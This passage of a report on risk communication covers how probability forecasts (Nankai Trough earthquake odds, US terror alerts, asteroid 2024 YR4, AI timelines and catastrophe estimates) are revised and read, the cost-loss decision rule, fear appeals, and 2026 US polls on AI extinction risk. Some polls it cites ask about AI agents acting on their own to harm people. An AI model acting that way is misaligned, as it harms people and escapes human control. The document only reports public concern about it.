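Until September 2025 the probability only rose, and people who expected the trend to continue were, unusually, right. The committee assumes that strain builds up between earthquakes, so each year without one raises the probability. An official told AFP that the chance was growing by about one percentage point a year, according to Fortune (2025). The same logic applies to other faults. Jiji Press' *Megaquake Probability Off Nemuro Rises to around 90 Pct* (2026) explains that the probability keeps rising until the expected earthquake occurs.

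The public may see a quiet year as another false alarm, even though another year of strain has raised the chance of an earthquake. AI risk numbers don't generally rise with time in this way. A forecast with a fixed deadline should even fall while nothing happens, because less of the period remains. AIRO's launch figures were 6% by 2050 and 0.47% by 2030. If 2030 ends without a catastrophe and nobody learns anything else, the first figure should fall to (6 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.0047), or about 5.6%. Readers could mistake that drop for good news about AI, when it would only reflect the time that had passed.

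The 2025 revision reflected doubts about the old estimate, not new seismic activity. The old figure relied on a model that predicts the next earthquake from how far the last one lifted the ground, using old records from a single port in Kochi Prefecture. The Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?* reports critics' objections that the historical documents are ambiguous and that construction work may have altered the ground. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Probability of the Next Megathrust Earthquake Along the Nankai Trough* had already acknowledged in April 2024 that no established model explained the trough's varied earthquakes. The committee widened the range to allow for errors in the records. It also published the much lower 20–50% estimate from the model it uses for other regions.

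The correction was honest, but it left one committee giving two conflicting ranges on the same day, and it confused people. Takashi Namba, the mayor of Shizuoka, called the gap between the ranges "extremely confusing", according to Tokyo Weekender, and the mayor of Tokoname feared that the wider range would weaken people's preparations. These are officials' worries rather than measurements, but they fit the experiments in which people trusted contradictory estimates less than a single range.

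Foreign headlines simplified the change in the other direction. The Nation Thailand's *Japan updates probability of Nankai Trough megaquake to as high as 90%* (2025) gave only the top of the range, although officials had stressed that the risk had not increased. A reader who remembered "80%" would have seen a rise, but the committee had lowered the bottom of its range by 20 points and added a second, even lower estimate.

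Jiji Press' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025) quotes the committee's chair, Naoshi Hirata, explaining that the earthquake "may be more than 30 years away but may come within a year". The committee put both ranges in the highest of its three risk categories, so that residents had the same reason to prepare whichever model they believed.

The public could not have learned from twelve quiet years which model was better. If the danger were the same every year, a 70% chance over 30 years would leave a 62% chance of 12 quiet years, and a 35% chance, the middle of the lower range, would leave an 84% chance. The quiet years therefore favor the lower figure by only about 1.4 to 1, and by less if the danger grows with time. Re-examining the records behind the number produced the evidence that forced the revision.

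### Five colors, two of them unused

The US government's color-coded terror alerts didn't use numbers, but they show what happens when a warning is repeated with little new information. The system began in March 2002 with five levels, from green for low risk through blue, yellow and orange to red. In nine years the national level never fell below yellow. Officials raised it to orange several times. In August 2006 they raised the level to red for flights from Britain to the United States, after British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners.

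The two lowest colors were never used, so yellow became the normal level. Travelers who heard at the airport that the level was orange couldn't tell what the threat was, what to do about it or when it would end. In 2009 a review panel found public indifference and a worrying lack of confidence in the system. The government replaced it in April 2011 with alerts that describe a particular threat and have an expiry date.

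Officials had a reason not to lower the level. They would be blamed if they lowered it and an attack followed, but nobody could prove them wrong if they kept it high and nothing happened. People in Hohle and Teigen's experiment similarly rated a forecaster worse who had lowered the odds of something that then happened.

A percentage has an advantage over a color here because it can change by small amounts, without anyone having to decide when the danger has crossed a line. But people could stop noticing an AI risk number in the same way if it stayed between 5% and 7% for years. An expiry date wouldn't solve this, since the danger doesn't end on a particular day.

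### An asteroid that reached 3%

The odds that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose and fell within weeks. Astronomers found it in December 2024 and calculated that it might hit on December 22, 2032. It was roughly 40–90 meters across, big enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025 the chance had passed 1%, and on February 18 NASA put it at 3.1%, the highest it had ever given for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week the chance had fallen to a few thousandths of a percent.

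The rise from 1% to 3% came from better measurement, although anyone following it might reasonably have expected 5% next. Astronomers first know an asteroid's future position only as a long strip of possible locations, and each new observation shortens the strip. As long as Earth is still inside the strip, it takes up a larger share of it, so the estimated chance of impact rises.

In a simplified example, the strip is a million kilometers long and every position in it is equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the strip to 400,000 kilometers and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.2%. But there was only about a 40% chance that Earth would still be inside, and otherwise the forecast would have dropped to zero. The average of the possible new forecasts is 0.4 × 3.2%, or about 1.3%, the same as the original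 forecast.

An asteroid's impact odds often rise before they fall sharply, and astronomers said at the time that this one's probably would. A 3.1% chance of impact meant a 96.9% chance that the asteroid would miss. It would be unfair to call the episode a false alarm, but someone who remembers only the frightening headline could easily do so.

The asteroid and AI differ in the size of their odds, but it matters more that astronomers got new evidence about the same orbit every few nights and knew the question would be settled years before 2032. No comparable observation could cut a 6% forecast of AI catastrophe to nearly zero in a week. Forecasts can rise on bad news about AI systems, but the good news is usually only that another month has passed without bad news.

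### Moving the date

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability have moved more visibly than forecasts of catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median forecast of 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. By November, Kokotajlo's forecast was "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of the year, the group published a new model, forecasting that AI would be able to take over programming in the early 2030s.

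In January 2026 the Guardian reported this change under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The revised forecast gave dates for what AI would be able to do, but no date for the end of humanity. The headline presented a later estimate for automated programming as a later date for humanity's possible destruction, and "delays" made it sound as if Kokotajlo controlled the timing.

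The group then moved its dates earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development by a lot. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's main reason for the earlier dates was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

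The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI earlier that month, from 2031 to about 2028. Nextgov/FCW, which covers technology in the US government, reported the shift under a headline that included the words "I was seriously wrong". That headline makes a revised forecast sound like an admission of error, which is harsh, because forecasters are supposed to revise their forecasts when they get new evidence.

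A forecaster's median date for human-level AI will move later even if they learn nothing except that it hasn't arrived yet. The invented timeline from earlier gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2028 and a median of 2032. If 2028 ends without it, the forecaster has to drop that 20% and scale the remaining 80% up to 100%. The new median is the year by which half of that 80% is used up, which is 2037, when the old timeline reached 60%. The median has moved five years later, although the forecaster hasn't changed their view of any later year relative to the others.

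To the public, a forecaster who moves a date later looks like a prophet who keeps postponing the end of the world, even though the forecaster had given it a one-in-five chance. The passage of time alone can push a forecast date later but not earlier, so a forecaster who moves a date earlier must have learned something or changed a judgment. The November revisions are therefore stronger evidence that something happened in AI than the previous delays were that nothing had.

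No known study has tested how people read these changes. Going by Hohle and Teigen's results, a reader who saw only the Guardian's headline would expect further delays, and one who saw only the November news would expect still earlier dates. Someone who followed the whole sequence would have less reason to expect either. Burgeno and Joslyn's results with students suggest that changing the date need not reduce trust in forecasters much if the new date proves more accurate. People will soon be able to check a forecast for 2027, unlike an estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2050.

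## From a number to a decision

A published probability helps listeners if it leads them to act better. Meteorologists have a simple rule for turning a probability into a decision. *Predictability and economic value* traces the rule to a 1922 paper by Ångström.

### When to take an umbrella

Suppose that carrying an umbrella all day is a nuisance worth $1 and that getting soaked is twice as bad:

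| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | lose $1 | lose $1 |
| Leave it at home | lose $2 | lose nothing |

Suppose taking an umbrella costs $1 and getting wet costs $2. If the chance of rain is 30%, people who leave the umbrella at home lose 0.3 × $2 = $0.60 on average. That is less than $1, so they should leave it. At 70% they would lose $1.40 on average, so they should take it. The two choices are equally good at 50%.

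In general, if protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, a person should protect when the probability p satisfies

p × L > C, or p > C / L

The ratio C/L is the cost-loss threshold. It depends on the person, not the weather, so two people who hear the same forecast can both be right to act differently.

Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in their five cities at what chance of rain they would take an umbrella on an hour's walk to a store and back. The average was 55.9% among people who took the forecast to mean a share of days like tomorrow, 53.5% among those who took it to mean a share of the time, and 50.6% among those who took it to mean a share of the region. These thresholds imply that people find carrying an umbrella about half as bad as getting wet. The last two groups, who thought some rain was certain, would take an umbrella at a slightly lower chance of rain, but the gap was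 at most a quarter of a standard deviation. How people interpret the percentage hardly matters for a decision this small.

The threshold drops as the possible loss grows. If the loss is a thousand times the cost of protection, as with a $300 repair that could save a $300,000 house, a probability above 0.1% is enough to justify protection.

Grumm's *Using Ensemble Prediction Systems for Decision Support Activities* describes a case from central Pennsylvania in December 2008. Forecasters expected three to five inches of snow overnight, enough to close an institution at a cost of more than $1 million. Staff overtime to prevent the closure would cost $3,000–4,000, so it was worth paying if the chance of that much snow was above about 0.4%. Only about an inch fell, and the forecaster felt like a failure. But Grumm puts the chance of more than three inches at about 40%, a hundred times that threshold.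 The institution could pay the overtime on 250 such nights and break even if it avoided one closure.

The rule minimizes the average loss over many occasions, but some losses happen only once. Stephenson (2025) therefore calculates how much the total loss can vary, as well as its average. People who could not recover from a loss have good reason to protect themselves even when its probability is below the threshold. Homeowners do this when they buy insurance, since on average they pay more in premiums than they get back.

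### Ten percent on the ground and in the air

Someone used to rain forecasts may read a 10% chance of AI catastrophe as "it won't happen", which is a sensible way to treat a 10% chance of rain because it is far too low to justify carrying an umbrella. Someone thinking of the aircraft in Axios' comparison reads it as an emergency. Suppose, using invented figures, that a passenger would lose $1,000 by missing a flight and values their own life at $10 million. They would stay on the ground if the chance of a crash were above 0.01%, and 10% is a thousand times that.

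Both listeners may understand the probability but have different costs and losses in mind, which the published number doesn't include. Official warnings may also encourage the first reaction. According to Grumm, the National Weather Service generally issues a watch when the chance of an event is about 50% and a warning when it is about 80%. People used to these thresholds may assume that a 10% risk doesn't deserve a warning.

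A small probability also has to be compared with the cost of protection over the same period. AIRO's launch figure of 0.47% by 2030 is almost five times the 0.1% threshold, while its figure of 0.01% for the next twelve months is a tenth of the threshold. People should use the first figure if they could pay once for protection that lasts until 2030, but if they had to pay every year, they should compare the yearly cost with the yearly risk.

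### Do numbers improve decisions?

People make better everyday weather decisions when they know how uncertain the forecast is. *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006) found that people without special training raised their expected earnings and took less risk when they knew how uncertain a temperature forecast was. In the road-salting game, students who saw only a temperature fell short of the best possible choices by an average of $330 a day. The shortfall was $223 for those who also saw the chance of freezing and $205 for those who saw that chance as a frequency. This is a reduction of roughly a third, an effect of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, though only among students who started with the more accurate forecasts.

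Ripberger and colleagues list fifteen studies that reach similar conclusions. Susan Joslyn, who ran the salting experiments with LeClerc, is an author of at least eight of them, so they provide less independent evidence than fifteen studies by separate groups would. Joslyn (2021) reports in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that the benefit doesn't depend on higher education.

A forecast has value only if it could change a decision. In *Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* (Yiannakoulias and Slavik, 2026), players planted eight crops, each of which might fail. A failed crop cost half of what a successful one earned, so players should plant whenever the chance of success was above a third. They could pay for a forecast of the chances. At the start, it was worth about $121 to a perfect player, but with three $100 crops left it was worth $25. Players sometimes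 paid too much and sometimes too little, but they roughly understood what a forecast was worth. The sample was small and not very diverse.

Probabilities can also make decisions worse when the event is rare and severe. LeClerc added an extreme cold night to the salting game. Students could pay $2,000 for a special salt treatment or risk a $12,000 penalty if the temperature fell to 0°F or below, so they should have paid whenever the chance was at least 17%. All of the students saw a forecast temperature. One group also saw the chance of 0°F or below, and another saw how much greater the odds were than on a typical winter night. The table shows how many paid for the special treatment:

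| Chance of 0°F or below | Better choice | Temperature only | Temperature and percentage | Temperature and comparison with a typical night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | don't pay | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | pay | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | pay | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | pay | 83% | 29% | 91% |

At 24%, the expected penalty was $2,880, above the $2,000 cost of protection. Yet only 18% of the students who saw the percentage paid for protection, compared with 74% of those who saw only "3°F". Each group had about two dozen students and the test covered a single night, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. On ordinary nights, the percentages had helped students avoid unnecessary salting.

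The students seem to have taken 24% to mean "probably not" without thinking further, much as someone might with a rain forecast. Of the experiments, this one most closely resembles a small chance of an AI catastrophe, and it suggests that a bare percentage can reassure people who ought to act. Comparing the odds with those on a typical night fixed this problem but led 41% of students to pay when they shouldn't have. No one can make the same comparison for AI, because there is no typical rate of AI catastrophe.

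### When listeners can't protect themselves

The cost-loss rule assumes that protection works. If it removes only a share r of the expected loss, a person should pay for it when

p × r × L > C, or p > C / (r × L)

If storm shutters prevent only half of the damage, the probability of a storm must therefore be twice as high for them to be worth buying. If nothing a person can do helps, r is zero, and no probability is high enough to justify paying. Someone in this position can sensibly ignore an AI risk number, whether it is 1% or 50%.

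Fear makes it harder to decide calmly. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behavior by frightening people. In 1992, Kim Witte proposed an influential account of how these messages work. In her account, listeners first judge the threat, meaning how bad it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can carry it out. If they think they can act effectively, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or dismissing the speaker.

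Reviews disagree about how much efficacy matters. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers with about 27,000 participants and found that fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Advice on what to do strengthened the effect, but the messages had some effect without it, and the review found no conditions under which they backfired. *Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behavior. In these, a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high. Very few experiments met these criteria, so neither review settles the question.

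Most of this research concerns health, where people can usually do something obvious, such as stop smoking or get vaccinated. The finding that fear appeals don't backfire is therefore weak evidence about AI, where a listener may not be able to think of anything to do.

People also ignore frightening warnings even when it is clear what to do. As Hurricane Ike approached the Gulf Coast in 2008, officials warned that people who stayed faced "certain death". According to LeClerc, 40% of residents under mandatory evacuation orders didn't comply. Leaving costs money, and some people may have nowhere to go.

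Fatalism is the belief that a disaster will do its damage whatever anyone does. *Countering Fatalism* (McClure, Allen and Walkey, 2001) found that readers were more likely to think earthquake damage preventable when a news report described particular buildings that had failed than when it described general destruction. Journalists can do something similar with AI by reporting the expert panel's separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress (1% and 5% by 2050), not just the overall 2%. Readers can then see that the danger depends on the pace of progress, which people can influence. No one has tested whether this makes readers less fatalistic.

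### What a citizen can do about AI

Ordinary people can vote, press politicians for rules, and change their own plans. Politicians have begun to offer proposals that people can support in the first two ways. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 and planned to brief other senators on AI's dangers.

One person's vote or letter almost never changes a law, so r is tiny. By the cost-loss rule, a citizen who considers only their own safety has no reason to do either. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman argues that voting can still be worthwhile for someone who cares about others. One person's chance of deciding a national election shrinks in proportion to the number of voters, but the benefit of a better result grows in proportion to the number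 of people affected, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

The same argument works for AI. Suppose a vote has a one in 100 million chance of bringing in a rule that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 5%, and that the catastrophe would kill 800 million people. (The effects of the vote and the rule are invented.) The vote would save 0.00000001 × 0.01 × 800 million = 0.08 lives on average. That is a large benefit for an hour in line, but the vote reduces the voter's own chance of dying by only about one in 100 billion. Communicators who present AI risk as a danger to "you" therefore use the weaker argument for political action.

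For personal plans, a forecast of when AI will reach a given ability is usually more useful than a chance of catastrophe. A student considering a five-year course can do little about extinction. But if there is a 50% chance that by graduation AI will be able to do the job the course leads to, the student can choose a different course.

### An 87% chance of winning

The best-tested case of probability forecasts discouraging people from acting comes from elections. US news sites that used to report only polls now also publish each candidate's chance of winning. Both numbers are percentages, but a narrow polling lead can mean a high chance of winning. Gelman gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% with a margin of error of four points. Reporters used to call this a dead heat, but it implies an 84% chance that the candidate will win the most votes.

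*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested how people react to a forecast of a candidate's share of the vote and to a forecast of the chance of winning. In its first study, 4,151 Americans read about an invented Senate race in which one candidate shared their views. Some saw the first kind of forecast, some saw the second, and some saw both. People told that the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5%. People given the equivalent forecast, an 87% chance of winning, expected the candidate to get 64.6% of the vote, which would be a landslide. Among those who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% seem to have mistaken it for the share of the vote.

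In the second study, 1,171 people played a game with money. In each of five rounds, players joined a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Winning was therefore worth $4 more than losing, so the cost-loss threshold was 25%, and a player who cared only about money should have voted only if their chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%. Before choosing, players saw both the expected vote shares and the chance of winning, which the researchers had set at random.

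Players voted less often as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance was 70% or 30%, and by 6.9 points when it was 90% or 10%. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect. Telling players that the group was larger or smaller made no difference either, so they probably weren't calculating their chance of casting the deciding vote. They seem to have had only a rough sense of whether their vote might matter.

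Critics disputed that the results of this game applied to real elections. The forecaster Nate Silver argued that the experiment showed that people were *under*confident. He had a point, because people who saw the 87% forecast put the candidate's chance at only 69.9%. But the same people expected a landslide. Another participant in the debate suggested that people can discount the percentage and still imagine a lopsided result, which could be what keeps them from voting.

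Oleg Urminsky, who studied the same question with Lucy Shen, objected that vote shares also mislead people, by making the favorite's chance look smaller than it is. Across four studies with 854 people, they found no significant effect of the type of forecast on whether people intended to vote. Westwood and colleagues' first study hadn't found a clear effect on intentions either. A member of that team replied that about 93% of respondents said they would vote, which leaves little room for a difference, and that people can easily say they'll vote even if they don't. Gelman concluded that both teams agree that chances of winning make people overestimate the margin, but that nobody knows whether this has ever changed an election.

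The misunderstanding is well established, but the effect on voting has been shown only in a game. Some evidence from real elections also suggests that people vote less when the result looks settled. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls had come out, though exit polls leave much less doubt than an 87% forecast. After the 2016 election, Hillary Clinton said people had apologized for not voting because they thought she didn't need them, but *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”* acknowledges that the research can't show whether forecasts decided that election.

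If people respond to AI risk numbers in the same way, those close to 0% or 100% would discourage action most. To someone who believes either LeCun's near-zero estimate or Yampolskiy's 99%, the outcome looks settled and a letter to a senator looks pointless. No known study has tested this. Elections also differ in that a voter whose side is far ahead can relax, whereas someone who hears that disaster is 99% likely may despair, and despair may not affect action in the same way as confidence.

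### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Rain falls or stays away regardless of what the forecaster announces. Forecasts about people don't work this way, because people can react to them.

Westwood and colleagues mention two possible cases from 2016. Shortly before the vote, FBI Director James Comey wrote to Congress about reopening the investigation of Clinton's emails, and he has said he did so because he was certain she would win. The Obama administration's response to Russian interference was muted, reportedly in part because it was also confident of her victory. If either decision hurt Clinton, that confidence contributed to her defeat.

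Forecasts can also affect other forecasts. On election night in 2018, an error in the website FiveThirtyEight's live model briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. A betting market's odds of a Republican win rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2–4 hundredths of a percentage point. AIRO's models may be influenced in the same way, because they choose their own web searches and can read other people's published estimates.

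If a warning about AI prompted people to prevent a disaster, it would probably look like a false alarm afterwards. Before the year 2000, programmers warned that computers would fail when the date changed. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked.

This can force forecasters to choose between being accurate and preventing a disaster, and better data can't resolve the conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 9% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precautions to reduce the real risk by half a point. If forecasters publish 9%, the risk falls to 4.5%, and their forecast is double the real risk. If they publish 6%, the risk falls to 6%, and the forecast is right. So 6% is the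 only accurate forecast, but the world is safer if they publish 9%.

Forecasts can also make themselves come true. Suppose that if governments hear there is a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030, they carry on as before and the chance stays at 20%, but if they hear 60%, they start crash programs and the chance rises to 60%. Either forecast would be accurate if published, so forecasters couldn't choose between them using only evidence about the technology. A commenter on Gelman's post made the same point about elections.

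The Cold War is a partial precedent. In the late 1950s, US officials forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful, but the United States was already building up its own force, and the Soviet Union later built up too. The mistaken forecast helped speed up the race that the officials had warned about.

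A short AI timeline could do the same. A company that believes a rival will have human-level AI in two years has more reason to spend heavily now and cut safety testing than one that expects it in twenty. Investors may also spend more. Axios reports that some people took Hubinger's warning for fear marketing because it came weeks before a sale of shares that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. If frightening forecasts attract money to AI companies, they speed up the work that forecasters are warning about. No known study has measured whether published timelines have this effect, or whether it outweighs the precautions they prompt.

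## How the public has reacted to AI risk numbers so far

In September 2026, millions of people came across an AI risk number for the first time. Within days, pollsters were asking Americans about AI and human survival. Researchers had already run a few experiments on how people respond to warnings about AI. We can learn about worry and persuasion from these polls and experiments, but much less about the effect of the number itself.

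### A resignation and a reply

On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported more than 110 million views. Within a day, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control.

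The percentage may not have caused the uproar that followed. Coxon's post had no percentage and still reached a huge audience. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% was at least as high as Hubinger's, and people had been quoting it for some time without a comparable reaction. Hubinger also combined a senior insider's agreement, a number, and an admission that the company had no plan, and any of the three could have alarmed people.

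According to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog SmarterArticles, Coxon went on the BBC that weekend and gave a worst-case timeline of two years, or six months to a year in one scenario. AIRO launched on September 11. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk each endorsed the idea.

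Politicians were divided. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen as wanting to "pump the brakes" until there were rules. President Trump said on September 11 that he worried about losing the AI race, not about extinction, and soon afterwards called the fears a hoax. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar formally unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence on September 23, with penalties modeled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. SmarterArticles notes that they had announced the bill on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, so it was probably not a response to Hubinger.

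### What the pollsters asked

Within about a week, Politico published a poll of 2,064 US adults, which the London firm Public First conducted online from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Asked about the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate" (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Some outlets rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026). The remaining 15% presumably weren't sure.

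"Terrified" overstates the result, since the largest of the three groups chose "moderate". The answers also don't correspond to specific percentages, so a respondent who agreed exactly with Hubinger could have chosen either "moderate" or "significant".

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. On September 30, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned, 35% somewhat). When asked to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own.

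The headline question in a poll published on October 8 by the Associated Press and the research center NORC was about the pace of AI development, not human survival. In the poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

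People's answers about what to do depended a lot on the options pollsters offered. Public First offered a choice between pausing development because AI is "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause, against 31% for continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down. Only 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Some of the 48% in the Public First poll probably wanted a slowdown and picked the closest option.

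In the Politico poll, 26% of respondents dismissed AI companies' warnings as marketing, and about half thought the executives issuing them were sincere. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, only 24% had even some trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the two samples are comparable, at least a quarter of Americans distrust these executives but believe they are sincere about the danger. These views are compatible, since people may find a warning more believable when it seems to go against the speaker's interests, as it can when an executive calls their own product deadly.

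### One opinion, three answers

An earlier poll could help show whether the September warnings changed minds. The nearest one on the same subject is an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, which asked 1,770 adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. SmarterArticles reports that 53% said somewhat or very likely, compares this with Politico's 63%, and concludes that belief "rose on cue".

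The samples are too large for chance to explain a ten-point gap, but differences between the questions can. Suppose someone holds the same opinion in all three polls, that there is a 10% chance AI will destroy humanity. Asked in the 2025 poll whether that outcome is likely, they should say no, which puts them among the unworried. On Public First's scale, they might reasonably call it a significant risk. When Quinnipiac asks how concerned they are, they could say "very".

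"Concerned" is the least precise of these words because it combines how likely people think the event is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% both have good reason to be very concerned.

The choice of an earlier poll can produce almost any story. In May and June 2026, a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports. Here are the survival questions in order:

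| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov (2023), November 20 | 1,989 adults | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News and YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument, May 29–June 3, 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to cause extinction | 27% likely |
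| Politico and Public First, September 13–15, 2026 | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, published September 30, 2026 | US adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The last column is implausible as a trend, because belief in AI extinction would have had to halve between October 2025 and June 2026 and then more than double in three months. The October and June polls both came before Coxon's post, yet the gap between them is more than twice the rise that SmarterArticles attributes to the post.

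Pollsters could avoid this by asking the same question every time, but they seldom do. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on American opinion about AI is rare, and that most surveys are snapshots. Quinnipiac did repeat one question. In March 2026, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported as a large rise since April 2025. In September, after three weeks of headlines about extinction, the figure was 53%. This is the cleanest comparison available, and it suggests that the headlines didn't make people more pessimistic about how AI will affect their own lives. It can't show whether they became more worried about extinction, because a person can expect AI to be useful day to day and still fear that it will eventually kill everyone.

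YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing human extinction rose among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The increase began before the September warnings, since YouGov had already found during 2025 that concern was higher than in March of that year. An increase after September 8 might therefore have happened anyway.

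The split by ideology suggests that people's reactions to a frightening number depend on more than the number itself. Conservatives could read the same posts and headlines as liberals. The two groups more likely took their cues from politicians, with Trump on one side and Sanders on the other. In mid-September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The gap was narrower in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, and equal shares of both groups called it almost certain.

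Even asking the same question on September 7 and again on September 14 wouldn't isolate the effect of Hubinger's number. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and Amodei's essay and Trump's dismissal came in the same week as the posts. The road-salting experiments showed the odds to some students and not others, so any difference between the groups had to come from the odds, but the September polls had no comparison group that was kept away from the news.

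### Likely, but not a priority

Jain's poll also asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6% named AI. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction was likely, including 25% who did not name AI and about 2% who did.

If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be 27% of 6%, or 1.6%. So voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were barely more likely than other voters to call AI a top issue (roughly 7% compared with 5%). Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", but they may instead see nothing that they or a politician could do, and so have no reason to act under the cost-loss rule. Or they may have said "likely" to express unease about AI rather than to give an estimate above 50%.

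SmarterArticles goes further and argues that the public didn't respond to the September warnings at all. But its best evidence is from before September. It cites a London march of about 300 people in February 2026, which the organizers called the largest AI safety protest ever, and a Gallup list of Americans' worries from March that didn't include AI. Neither can show what people did after hearing Hubinger's number. Repeating Jain's two questions would be more useful, because it could show whether the 2% has grown.

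### Fifty deaths or everyone

In the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth expert survey, which closed three months before Coxon's post, members of the public gave a 35% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while experts gave 62%. The experts most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is an even chance it comes by 2035.

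Judging by this question, Americans are less worried than experts, but they look far more worried in the polls on human survival. In those polls, 53% called the destruction of humanity likely, while the expert panel gave a 2% chance of even a tenth of humanity dying by 2050.

Taken literally, the public's answers are hard to reconcile. Anything that destroys humanity also kills at least 50 people, so nobody should give the smaller event a lower chance. If most people really thought AI would probably destroy humanity, the typical answer about the smaller event should be above 50%, not 35%. The deadline could explain part of this, because the Institute's question stopped at 2050 and the polls on survival had no end date. The samples also differed. But the simplest explanation is that people express how they feel about AI when they answer in words, and do something closer to estimating when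 they have to give a percentage.

This makes it hard to predict how people would react to a published number. Someone who has told a pollster that extinction is likely could find a 2% forecast reassuring and the 62% forecast alarming, even though the 62% forecast concerns a much smaller disaster. A message that quotes both might make people worry less about the end of the world and more about power failures, which would arguably be an improvement.

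### A control argument about music

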